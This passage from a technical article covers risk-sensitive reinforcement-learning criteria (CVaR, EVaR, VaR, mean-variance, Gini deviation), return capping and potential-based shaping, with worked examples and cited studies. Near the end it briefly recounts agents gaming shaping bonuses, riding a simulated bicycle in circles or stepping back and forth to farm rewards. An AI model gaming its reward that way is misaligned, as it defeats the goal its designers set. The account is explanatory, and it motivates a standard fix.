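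In the running example at α = 0.8, the safe action is worth 4 and the risky one 3.75. If we triple the rewards and subtract 7, the safe action returns 5 and the risky one returns 23 or −7. The mean of the worst 80% of the risky action's returns is then (0.5 × (−7) + 0.3 × 23)/0.8 = 4.25, which equals 3 × 3.75 − 7, so the safe action still ranks higher. Halving the original rewards, which reversed the ERM agent's choice at β = 0.1, gives values of 2 and 1.88, so the CVaR agent still chooses the safe action. The choice switches at α = 5/6 for every k and c.

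The level α is a fraction of probability, so it means the same thing whether rewards are in dollars or cents. Dividing rewards by σ therefore doesn't change a CVaR agent's risk aversion, as long as the same σ applies to all the rewards being compared. Training also needs little adjustment. The CVaR gradient that Tamar and colleagues derive weights each trajectory in the tail by the difference between its return and the quantile at the edge of the tail. A constant shift cancels in that difference, while scaling rewards by k multiplies the gradient by k.

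Some quantities inside a CVaR algorithm do change when the returns are scaled by k and then shifted by c. If η is the best value in the formula for the original returns, kη + c is the best value for the new ones. A designer who stores η, for instance to initialise the augmented state that CVaR planning requires, has to convert it along with the rewards.

### Coherent measures as worst-case averages

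Tamar and colleagues use a representation theorem that provides another way to show the same invariance. On a finite set of outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the lowest expected return over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, this set contains all distributions that multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α.

At α = 0.8 the largest multiplier is 1.25, so the probability that the risky action returns 0 can rise from 0.5 to 0.625. This lowers the expected return to 0.375 × 10 = 3.75. Positive scaling and shifting of the rewards does not change the set of allowed probabilities. It turns each expectation E[G] into kE[G] + c, so the lowest expectation changes in the same way.

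Mean-semideviation, another coherent example in the paper, is expressed in terms of returns as the mean minus a multiple, between 0 and 1, of the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the risky action is worth 5 − 0.5 × 3.54 = 3.23. Tripling the rewards raises this value to 9.70 and the safe action's value from 4 to 12, so the agent chooses the safe action in both cases.

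### Why CVaR escapes the result on expected utility

Among expected-utility agents, only those with linear utility keep their rankings under both shifts and positive scaling. CVaR also keeps its rankings under both, but it doesn't rank policies by expected return, so it cannot be an expected utility. A small variation of the running example shows the difference.

Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent gets to choose at all. On heads it receives 20, and on tails it chooses between the safe and the risky action. For an expected-utility agent, heads contributes ½u(20) to both plans, so the coin can't affect the choice. For a CVaR agent at α = 0.8, the two plans are worth

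safe: (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 20)/0.8 = 10,
risky: (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.3 × 20)/0.8 = 10.63.

The agent preferred the safe action without the coin, but now it prefers the risky one. Every result of tails falls within the worst 80% of the distribution, so only the mean of each action matters. Under expected utility, a preference cannot depend on what could have happened elsewhere, and the proof that led to linear utility relied on this independence.

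*A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (Chambers, Liu and Wang, 2023) places CVaR, which banks call Expected Shortfall, in Yaari's 1987 dual theory of choice. An expected-utility agent transforms the outcomes and averages them using their true probabilities, whereas a dual-theory agent keeps the outcomes unchanged and distorts the probabilities. For CVaR, the distortion replaces each cumulative probability p with p/α, capped at 1. In the running example, this raises the cumulative probability of a return of 0 from 0.5 to 0.625, and averaging the returns with the distorted probabilities gives 3.75 again.

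A distortion changes probabilities according to the order of the outcomes, regardless of their size. Chambers and colleagues prove that probability distortions are the only transformations of distributions that commute with every increasing continuous transformation of the outcomes. Distorting the probabilities before or after replacing G with kG + c therefore gives the same distribution. The criterion then takes the mean of that distribution, so the value changes from v to kv + c. This argument applies to every criterion in the dual theory, whether or not it is risk-averse.

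A still wider family of criteria tolerates both changes. *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index* (Safra and Segal, 1997) uses "constant risk aversion" for preferences that are unchanged by both added constants and positive scaling, a stronger property than the constant risk aversion of exponential utility. Safra and Segal combine this property with other axioms to derive several specific forms, including a version of disappointment aversion and a generalisation of the Gini index of inequality.

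### Entropic value-at-risk

ERM can regain scale invariance if the criterion chooses β itself. Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, does this at a given level α between 0 and 1. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, write it as

EVaR(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(G) + (log α)/β }.

Since log α is negative, the second term is a penalty. Increasing β shrinks this penalty but also lowers the ERM, and the supremum balances the two effects.

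The scaling identity for ERM shows what happens to EVaR when every return grows by a factor k:

EVaR(kG) = sup over β > 0 of { k ERM_{kβ}(G) + (log α)/β }
= k × sup over β > 0 of { ERM_{kβ}(G) + (log α)/(kβ) }
= k EVaR(G).

The last step holds because kβ ranges over all positive values as β does. Multiplying the returns by k divides the best β by k, a correction that a user of ERM must make by hand. Adding a constant c to the returns adds c to ERM at every β, and therefore to the supremum, so EVaR is also translation invariant.

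For the risky action at α = 0.8, the best β is about 0.152. ERM is then 3.26 and the penalty is 1.47, so EVaR is 1.79. The safe action's ERM is 4 at every β, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as β grows, so its EVaR is 4, although no β attains the supremum. Halving the rewards doubles the risky action's best β to 0.305 and halves its EVaR to 0.90. The safe action's EVaR falls to 2, so the agent prefers the safe action at both scales.

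Su and colleagues recommend EVaR partly because they find β hard to interpret, whereas EVaR's α closely resembles CVaR's. EVaR can be far more cautious than CVaR at the same level, although they describe it as a good approximation. In this example CVaR is 3.75, more than twice EVaR's 1.79. The CVaR agent accepts the risky action once α exceeds 5/6, while the EVaR agent does so only above about 0.98. An α tuned for one criterion should therefore be checked before it is used for the other.

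### Quantiles tolerate more, and miss more

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, which is the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least α. CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles up to level α.

Let φ be any strictly increasing continuous function, and replace every return G with φ(G). The outcomes keep their order, so VaR becomes φ(VaR) and the ranking by VaR doesn't change. Shifts and positive scaling are special cases. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, consider rankings that depend only on the distribution and give every uncertain return a certainty equivalent. They show that if every increasing continuous change preserves such a ranking, it must be a ranking by some quantile, apart from reversed rankings and the trivial one in which everything ties.

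Such changes do not, in general, preserve the optimal action under CVaR. At α = 0.8, the safe action has the higher CVaR, 4 against 3.75. Squaring the returns, which are all non-negative here, gives 16 for the safe action and 100 or 0 for the risky one. The risky action's CVaR becomes 0.3 × 100/0.8 = 37.5, so the choice flips. A much milder change, stretching only the returns above 4 so that 10 becomes 11, also flips the choice by raising the risky action's CVaR to 4.13. VaR at α = 0.8 is higher for the risky action before and after either change, because that action's 0.8-quantile is its larger payment.

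The same insensitivity is VaR's main weakness. If the risky action's bad outcome were −1000 instead of 0, its VaR at α = 0.8 would still be 10, while its CVaR would fall to −621.

VaR is also not superadditive. Suppose two independent projects each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise return 0. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one loses 100 is 7.84%, so the VaR of the total is −100. VaR is therefore not coherent, even though it satisfies the two axioms that keep rankings unchanged under shifts and positive scaling.

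### Capping the return

CVaR does tolerate one useful nonlinear change, which is to cap returns at C by replacing G with min(G, C). The set of policies that maximise CVaR stays the same if C is at least the α-quantile of every optimal policy's return.

The proof uses the description of CVaR as an average of quantiles. Write q(x) for the quantile of G at level x. Capping G replaces each quantile q(x) with min(q(x), C), so

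CVaR(min(G, C)) = (1/α) ∫ min(q(x), C) dx ≤ (1/α) ∫ q(x) dx = CVaR(G),

with both integrals running from 0 to α. Equality holds exactly when C is at least the α-quantile, since the cap then changes none of the quantiles in the average. Every optimal policy thus keeps its value V, the highest CVaR available. A policy that was not optimal had a value below V, and capping can only lower it further, so no new policy becomes optimal.

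If the cap clears the quantile of some optimal policies but not others, only those it clears remain optimal. A cap below all of their quantiles may change the choice:

| α | Cap | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 4 | 3.75 | Safe |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | Safe |
| 0.9 | None | 4 | 4.44 | Risky |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 4 | 4.22 | Risky |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.78 | Safe |

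At α = 0.8 the safe action is optimal and its quantile is 4, so a cap of 4 preserves the choice. At α = 0.9 the risky action is optimal and its quantile is 10, and a cap of 4 removes so much of its good outcome that the choice wrongly switches. The row with a cap of 9.5 shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, since any cap above 9 preserves the choice at α = 0.9.

Capping can change the ranking of the other policies. Suppose a third action always gives a reward of 3. At α = 0.8 without a cap, its CVaR of 3 is below the risky action's 3.75. A cap of 4 lowers the risky action's CVaR to 1.50, so the third action ranks above it.

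### Return capping as a training method

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen et al., 2025) caps returns to make training more efficient. The standard policy gradient for CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of the sampled trajectories, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of them. When the policy tries a better action early in training, the resulting high-return trajectory is usually discarded, so the policy doesn't learn from it. If all the returns in the worst fraction are equal, the gradient vanishes.

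Their method keeps every trajectory, caps its return, and maximises the *expected* capped return. They prove that when C equals the α-quantile of a CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises E[min(G, C)] also maximises CVaR. The formula with η gives a short proof. Since

E[min(G, C)] = C − E[(C − G)₊],

a policy maximises the expected capped return exactly when it maximises C − (1/α) E[(C − G)₊], the expression inside the supremum at η = C. No policy can push that expression above its own CVaR, and the optimal policy reaches its CVaR at this C. Any other policy that does equally well must therefore be optimal too.

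If the agent maximises the expectation of the capped return instead of its CVaR, a high cap can make it choose the wrong action. In the running example at α = 0.8, a cap of 4 gives expected capped returns of 4 for the safe action and 2 for the risky one, which is the right order. A cap of 10 leaves every return unchanged, so the agent maximises ordinary expected return and prefers the risky action, with 5 against 4.

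Mead and colleagues put the cap into the rewards by replacing each step's reward with the change in the capped running total. If the rewards are 3, 3 and −2 and the cap is 4, the running totals are 3, 6 and 4, the capped totals are 3, 4 and 4, and the new rewards are 3, 1 and 0. Their formula uses undiscounted totals. With discounting, the designer would need to take differences of the capped discounted totals and divide the difference at step t by γᵗ.

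The right cap depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown during training. The algorithm gradually moves the cap, C, towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid minimum, because it cannot exceed the best CVaR, which cannot exceed the optimal policy's α-quantile. The result for the correct cap is exact. Muni and colleagues call reward capping a heuristic, which is fair for the algorithm because it has to estimate the cap.

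Mead and colleagues compared the method with the standard CVaR gradient and with a stronger baseline of their own, CVaR-PPO, which applies the PPO algorithm to only the worst trajectories.

- In a betting game with six rounds and an 80% chance of winning each bet, return capping gave the highest CVaR at α = 0.2. The standard gradient learned to bet almost nothing.
- In a driving task at α = 0.05, return capping and CVaR-PPO performed similarly. But two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal, and the main comparison excludes them.
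- In a continuous maze where the short route passes a guard who sometimes imposes a large penalty, all six return-capping runs found the CVaR-optimal detour at α = 0.05. Only two of six CVaR-PPO runs did, and no run of the standard gradient reached the goal.
- In a discrete version of the maze, CVaR-PPO also found the detour reliably, but return capping needed about half as many steps in the environment.

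The results are encouraging, but they come from a few runs in small environments, some of which the researchers modified to make the risk-averse policy harder to find.

The choice of minimum cap mattered more than the theory would suggest. In both mazes, setting it to the optimal policy's quantile gave the worst results, and lower values worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap leads the policy to the short, risk-neutral route before it has discovered the detour. With a low cap, long and short routes earn the same capped return at first, so the agent continues to explore. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, however, a low minimum gave inconsistent results. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took a further 400,000 training steps to obtain.

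The minimum cap is also in units of reward, so a designer who rescales the rewards must rescale it too. In Lunar Lander, Mead and colleagues set it to 200 and give the optimal policy's quantile as 270. If someone halved the rewards but left the minimum at 200, it would correspond to 400 in the original units, far above the correct cap. CVaR would still rank the policies the same way, but the algorithm would move towards maximising the expected return.

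## Mean-variance: the answer depends on how the criterion is written

Penalised mean-variance, E[G] − λ Var[G], tolerates constant shifts but not positive scaling. Adding c to every return raises the mean by c and leaves the variance as it was, so every policy's value rises by c. Multiplying every return by k multiplies the mean by k but the variance by k²:

E[kG + c] − λ Var[kG + c] = k( E[G] − kλ Var[G] ) + c.

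Under the scaled rewards, the agent ranks policies as if its penalty were kλ instead of λ. Dividing λ by k restores the original ranking, just as dividing β by k does for ERM.

"Mean-variance" is also used loosely for several other criteria built from the mean and variance. Both changes preserve optimal policies under some of these criteria, and neither does under others.

### Six ways to combine mean and variance

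Mean-variance optimisation goes back to Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios (Xia and Yu, 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*). *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists four versions for reinforcement learning: the highest mean with a cap on the variance, the lowest variance with a floor on the mean, the mean divided by the standard deviation (SD), and the mean minus a multiple of the SD. The table adds the penalised form and a quadratic utility. Its last column gives the correction that restores the original ranking after G becomes kG + c.

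| Criterion | Constant shift | Positive scaling | Correction for kG + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[G] − λ Var[G] | Harmless | Can change the choice | Replace λ by λ/k |
| Highest mean with Var[G] ≤ v | Harmless | Can change the choice | Replace v by k²v |
| Lowest variance with E[G] ≥ m | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Replace m by km + c |
| E[G] − b E[G²] | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Replace b by b/(k + 2bc), if k + 2bc > 0 |
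| E[G] / SD[G] | Can change the choice | Harmless | Subtract c from the mean |
| E[G] − q SD[G] | Harmless | Harmless | None |

**Penalised variance.** At λ = 0.05, the safe action is worth 4 and the risky one 3.75. Adding 3 to every reward gives 7 and 6.75, so the agent still chooses the safe action. Halving every reward gives 2 for the safe action and 2.5 − 0.05 × 6.25 = 2.19 for the risky one, so the agent switches to the risky action. The switch occurs at a factor of 0.8, which lowers the effective penalty from 0.05 to the threshold of 0.04.

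The criterion can also be written to maximize the mean subject to a cap on the variance. Suppose the cap is 10. The risky action has a variance of 25, so the agent has to pick the safe one. Halving the rewards cuts the risky action's variance to 6.25, which is under the cap. The agent then picks the risky action, because its mean is 2.5 and the safe action's is 2. Constant shifts don't affect the choice, because they leave every variance the same and change every mean by the same amount.

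The variance cap is in squared units of reward, so it has to fall from 10 to 2.5 when the rewards halve. Finding the best policy under such a cap is computationally hard in general. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor approximate it by squaring the amount by which the variance exceeds the cap and subtracting a multiple of that square from the expected return. If rewards are multiplied by k and the cap by k², the squared excess grows by a factor of k⁴ while the expected return grows by a factor of k, so the designer must also divide the penalty's multiplier by k³.

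**A floor on the mean.** Suppose the agent picks the action with the lowest variance among those with a mean of at least 4.5. The safe action's mean is 4, so the agent takes the risky one. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the safe action's mean rises to 5, and the agent switches to it because its variance is zero. Doubling the rewards has the same effect. Halving them leaves both means below 4.5, so no action qualifies.

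**Quadratic utility.** With b = 0.02, the criterion E[G] − bE[G²] gives the safe action a score of 4 − 0.02 × 16 = 3.68 and the risky one 5 − 0.02 × 50 = 4. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, the safe action scores 14 − 0.02 × 196 = 10.08 and the risky one 15 − 0.02 × 250 = 10, so the agent switches to the safe action. Adding any constant greater than 8 causes this switch. Doubling the original rewards does too, since the safe action then scores 6.72 and the risky one 6.

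This is an expected-utility criterion whose utility function is neither linear nor exponential, so some shifts change its rankings. Pratt's measure of local risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals 2b/(1 − 2bx) for this utility. It doubles from 0.05 at a return of 5 to 0.10 at a return of 15, so the agent becomes more cautious as its returns rise.

**The mean divided by the standard deviation** is known in finance as the Sharpe ratio. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor assume that every policy's variance stays above some positive number, because the ratio is undefined when the return has zero variance. We can meet that condition by replacing the safe action with a cautious one that returns 6 or 2 with equal probability. The cautious action has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so its ratio is 2, while the risky action's ratio is 5/5 = 1.

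Scaling multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by k, so the ratios stay the same. Subtracting 4 from every return lowers the means to 0 and 1 without changing the standard deviations. The ratios become 0 and 0.2, and the agent now prefers the risky action. If the mean is negative, a larger standard deviation raises the ratio. For example, a mean of −2 gives a ratio of −1 when the standard deviation is 2, and −0.5 when it is 4.

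**The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation**, E[G] − q SD[G], changes from v to kv + c when the return G becomes kG + c with k > 0, because SD[kG + c] = k SD[G]. The multiplier q has no units, like CVaR's α. At q = 0.25, the safe action is worth 4 and the risky one 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 3.75. Halving the rewards gives 2 and 1.875, and adding 3 to the original rewards gives 7 and 6.75, so the agent chooses the safe action in all three cases.

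Maximising the ratio is the same as maximising the difference with q = κ, where κ is the highest ratio that any policy achieves. This is because no policy can have E[G] − κ SD[G] above zero, and the policies with the best ratio reach exactly zero. Scaling the returns leaves κ unchanged, but shifting them changes it. In the example, κ falls from 2 to 0.2 when every return drops by 4, which makes the agent far more tolerant of risk. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar parameter in its policy iteration algorithm, which solves a problem for a fixed κ, resets κ to the ratio that the solution achieves, and repeats until κ stops changing.

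### A quadratic utility with a moving centre

The penalised form and the quadratic utility look alike, since each subtracts a quadratic term from the mean, yet only the quadratic utility is sensitive to shifts. An identity that Xia and Yu use for planning shows why. The average squared distance between G and a number y is smallest when y is the mean, and that smallest value is the variance. It follows that

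E[G] − λ Var[G] = max over y of E[ G − λ(G − y)² ].

For any fixed y, the expression inside the expectation is a quadratic utility centred on y. Penalised mean-variance uses the best y for each policy, so the centre depends on the policy. If every return rises by c, the best y also rises by c, so G − y is unchanged and the value rises by c.

A fixed centre cannot adjust in this way. The criterion E[G] − 0.02 E[G²] ranks policies the same way as E[G − λ(G − y)²] with λ = 0.05 and the centre y fixed at 15. The table shows the effect of shifting the returns while the centre either stays at 15 or shifts with them.

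| Rewards | Centre y | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | −2.05 | −1.25 | Risky |
| 10 added | 15 | 13.95 | 13.75 | Safe |
| 10 added | 25 | 7.95 | 8.75 | Risky |

With the original rewards, 15 lies above every possible return, so the squared term strongly favours higher returns. After the shift, 15 lies in the middle of the returns, so the squared term mainly penalises spread. Moving the centre from 15 to 25 restores the original choice.

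Scaling the returns by k can change the optimal policy even when the centre y is free to move. The best y also scales by k, but the squared distance scales by k².

Xia and Yu turn the identity into an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It sets y to the mean return of the current policy, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats. For a fixed y, finding the best policy is an ordinary expected-reward problem on a state augmented with y minus the rewards received so far. The algorithm always converges, but sometimes only to a local optimum. In their experiments, it found the global optimum in portfolio selection and queueing control, but local optima in inventory management.

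The running example also has a local optimum for some values of λ. At λ = 0.041, the safe action has value 4 and the risky one 3.975. If the algorithm starts from the risky action, it sets y = 5. For this y, the safe action scores 3.959 and the risky one still scores 3.975, so the algorithm stops at the worse action. From the same start at λ = 0.05, it switches to the safe action. Multiplying the rewards by 0.82 lowers the effective λ from 0.05 to 0.041, so rescaling can prevent the algorithm from finding the optimal action even when that action stays the same. A constant shift doesn't do this, because y shifts by the same amount as the returns.

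### When a larger reward lowers the value

Penalised mean-variance is also not monotone, a weakness that ERM and CVaR don't share. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 40 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is never worse and sometimes much better. But its mean is 4 and its variance is 1600 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 144, so at λ = 0.05 it scores 4 − 7.2 = −3.2, and the agent takes the certain 0. ERM at β = 0.1 gives the same gamble a value of 1.03.

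Whether the problem appears depends on the scale of the rewards. With a prize of 20 instead of 40, the gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 36, so it scores 0.2 and the agent accepts it. Doubling the rewards makes the agent reject the gamble, even though it carries no possible loss.

The quadratic utility G − λ(G − y)² rises until G = y + 1/(2λ) and falls beyond that point. At λ = 0.05, increasing a return that is already more than 10 above the mean therefore lowers the policy's value. The gamble's value peaks at 0.56 with a prize of 11.1, drops to zero at 22.2, and is negative for larger prizes. An agent that could discard part of a prize of 40 would discard nearly 29 of it. In the original safe-or-risky choice, the highest return is only 5 above the mean, so this problem doesn't arise.

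Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead doesn't fix this. At q = 0.25, a 5% chance of 40 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8.72, so it scores −0.18, below a certain 0. Like VaR, this criterion isn't coherent, although shifts and scaling don't change its rankings. The agent therefore rejects a 5% chance of a prize of any size. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *An Alternative to Variance* that most practical measures of variability, including variance and standard deviation, are not monotone.

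The failure can also affect learning. Suppose a policy reaches a goal with probability p, and success returns x more than failure. Apart from a constant, its penalised value is

px − λx²p(1 − p).

A small increase in p raises this value only if λx(1 − 2p) < 1. With λ = 0.05 and x = 40, increasing p lowers the value until p passes 0.25, even though certain success gives the highest value. An agent that starts with a 10% success rate and improves its policy in small steps will therefore move towards never reaching the goal. Halving the rewards removes this problem, because λx falls from 2 to 1 and the condition then holds for every p above zero.

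### The variance of single rewards

Some algorithms penalise the variance of the reward at each step instead of the variance of the return G. Let R be the reward at a random step, where step t is chosen with probability proportional to γ^t. The criterion is E[R] − λ Var[R]. Its mean term ranks policies by expected return, because E[R] = (1 − γ)E[G]. Luo and colleagues explain that supporters of this criterion use Var[R] because Var[G] is at most Var[R]/(1 − γ)², so a low per-step variance limits the variance of the return.

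Two trajectories can have the same return but different per-step variances. If one has rewards of 2 and 2 and another has rewards of 0 and 4, both have an undiscounted return of 4. With equal weight on the two steps, the per-step variance is 0 for the first trajectory and 4 for the second. Because the criterion depends on how rewards are spread over time, checking whether a reward change turns every return G into kG + c does not establish whether it preserves the optimal policies. Scaling rewards by k still changes λ into kλ. Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if the constant also applies after the episode ends, but changing the reward at one step can matter even when it raises every return equally. Potential-based shaping can also alter the per-step variance because it changes how rewards are spread over time.

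Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a safe route has a deterministic return. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of that return at zero but increases the per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4. These figures match a route with ten rewards of −1 followed by the goal reward, all weighted equally.

Raising the goal reward can make the agent avoid the goal, even when the route there is deterministic. With the same equal weights and λ = 0.05, the route scores −0.91 when the goal reward is 20 and −4.22 when it is 40. Wandering forever at −1 per step has no variance and scores −1, so the agent goes to the goal when the reward is 20 and avoids it when the reward is 40.

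The same reversal occurred in an actual algorithm, mean-variance policy iteration, which Zhang, Liu and Whiteson published in 2021. It replaces each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λry,

where y is the current policy's average reward per step, and then runs an ordinary risk-neutral learner. Apart from a constant, this is the quadratic utility centred on y. In the maze experiment of Luo and colleagues, λ was 0.2 and y started at about −0.1, so any reward above 2.4 was already past the peak of the utility. A goal reward of 20 became about −61, and one of 40 became −281.5. At −61, reaching the goal still cost less than wandering until the 100-step limit. At −281.5 it cost more, and the algorithm no longer found the route to the goal.

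### Replacing variance with Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose a different penalty, Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws of the return:

GD[G] = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|.

The Gini deviation of a return is GD[G] = ½E|G₁ − G₂|, where G₁ and G₂ are independent draws of the return. Variance has the same form but squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value. Adding a constant to every return leaves G₁ − G₂ unchanged, and multiplying returns by k > 0 multiplies the Gini deviation by k, not k². Both changes therefore preserve the optimal policies under E[G] − λ GD[G]. The risky action has a mean return of 5, and two draws differ by 10 half the time, so its Gini deviation is 2.5. At λ = 0.5 it is worth 3.75, against 4 for the safe action. Halving the rewards gives 1.88 against 2, so the safe action is still better.

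This criterion is also monotone if λ is at most 1. Written in terms of the quantiles q(x) of the return, it is

E[G] − λ GD[G] = ∫ q(x) ( 1 − λ(2x − 1) ) dx,

with x running from 0 to 1. The weight falls from 1 + λ on the lowest returns to 1 − λ on the highest. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, and the criterion is in fact coherent. Above 1, the best returns count against the policy. In the maze, Luo and colleagues used λ = 1.2, which gives a negative weight to the top 8% of returns. At that setting, a 10% chance of 40 scores 4 − 1.2 × 3.6 = −0.32, so the agent would again prefer a certain 0.

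#### The experiments

Luo and colleagues compared the new penalty with four variance-based methods: a direct policy gradient for E[G] − λ Var[G], two other algorithms that penalise the return's variance, and mean-variance policy iteration.

The maze was a six-by-six grid with a reward of −1 per step. The shortest route passed through a cell whose reward was −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of −1. A longer route avoided the cell, so it had a slightly lower expected return but no randomness. The researchers measured how often each method took the longer route over ten training runs, first with a goal reward of 20 and then with 40.

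The direct policy gradient did well with the smaller goal reward, but all three methods based on return variance did worse with the larger one. The Gini method learned the longer route in both cases. For policies that always reach the goal, the extra 20 is almost exactly a constant shift, so it should barely affect their ranking by penalised mean-variance. Luo and colleagues attribute the decline to training, because the variance gradient contains the squared return and becomes noisier as returns grow. The experiment shows that an algorithm can be sensitive to a shift that barely changes how its objective ranks policies. An estimator that squares the distance from the mean instead of the return would avoid this sensitivity if it estimated the mean from separate trajectories.

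In Lunar Lander, a successful landing earns a reward of 100, and landing on the right adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral learner and landed more often on the left.

Further experiments used three simulated robot tasks with added noisy regions. The Gini method earned higher returns than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in the noisy regions. Mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid them. In two other tasks, where the noise faded as the robot moved forward, only the Gini method showed a clear tendency to move forward.

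The penalties in Lunar Lander differed greatly in strength. The noise has a variance of 8,100 and a Gini deviation of about 51. With λ = 0.6, the Gini method subtracted about 30 for the noise on a right-hand landing. The variance-based methods used λ between 0.2 and 0.4. The direct gradient used 0.4, so it subtracted 3,240 for the same noise, more than thirty times the reward for landing. Matching the Gini penalty would have required a λ of about 0.004, but the smallest value tried for any variance-based method was 0.2.

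The trap for learning agents may also have contributed. At λ = 0.4, if a successful landing is worth 100 more than a failure, raising the success rate lowers the penalised value until the rate reaches about 49%. With Gini deviation, a higher success rate always raises the value if λ is below 1, whatever the size of the reward. The results are good evidence that variance penalties are hard to tune when rewards are large, but weaker evidence that a well-chosen variance penalty would fail.

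Luo and colleagues also warn against scaling down the rewards to stabilize the gradient, because this can change which policy is optimal. The warning follows from the algebra, but their experiments don't test it directly, since they raise a goal reward and never rescale all rewards together.

#### Other measures of spread

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, extended the comparison to nine measures of spread and replaced the biased Gini gradient of the earlier work with an unbiased one. A constant shift changes none of the nine. Variance and semi-variance, which counts only returns below the mean, grow with the square of the rewards. The other seven grow in proportion to the rewards:

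- standard deviation and its below-the-mean version, semi-standard deviation
- Gini deviation
- the average distance from the mean, and from the median
- the range between two quantiles
- CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus CVaR.

Subtracting a fixed multiple of any of these seven from the mean gives a criterion under which both shifts and scaling preserve optimal policies. For CVaR deviation, the criterion is (1 − λ)E[G] + λ CVaR(G). When λ is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of expected return and CVaR, so it is also coherent.

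Variance and semi-variance were again the hardest to train. In a similar maze with four kinds of random reward, their gradients were much noisier than those of the other seven measures, all of which produced risk-averse policies. In Lunar Lander, CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, semi-standard deviation and average distance from the mean each led to left-hand landings more than 80% of the time. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, penalising any of the seven gave higher returns than a risk-neutral baseline, so making returns less variable did not require a lower average.

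Scale-invariant measures did not always train well. Training with standard deviation worked well in the maze when the random rewards were normally distributed or close to it, but worse with other distributions. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with either standard deviation or distance from the median landed on the left less than 60% of the time. Luo and colleagues found CVaR deviation and Gini deviation the most consistent across tasks, and CVaR deviation also worked over a relatively wide range of λ.

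## Potential-based shaping when returns are random

If the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent that explores at random rarely receives it and learns slowly. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, but an agent may earn more by collecting bonuses than by reaching the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In a simpler example from Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), an agent moves along a row of states, receiving −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does best by going back and forth forever.

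Potential-based shaping removes this loophole by reducing the agent's reward when it loses progress. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential rises by 3 with each state to the right, a step right gives a reward of 2 and a step left gives −4. The two steps together give −2, the same as without shaping.

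Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition preserves the optimal policies under expected return, whatever the potential function and the transition probabilities. Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025). The usual proof concerns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any policy, so a policy that falls short of the optimum by 2 still does after shaping.

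This proof averages over next states at every step and assumes that the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal. Neither step can generally be used for a static risk criterion. A proof about single trajectories avoids both because it doesn't involve probabilities.

### Adding up the bonuses along one trajectory

Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}))
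= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and ends but not on the path.

The final term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes in two common cases. In an episodic task, the designer can set the potential of every terminal state to zero. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if γ < 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the shaped return is

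G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

With a fixed start state, Φ(s₀) is the same for every trajectory. Shaping therefore shifts every return by the same constant, even if the environment or policy is random.

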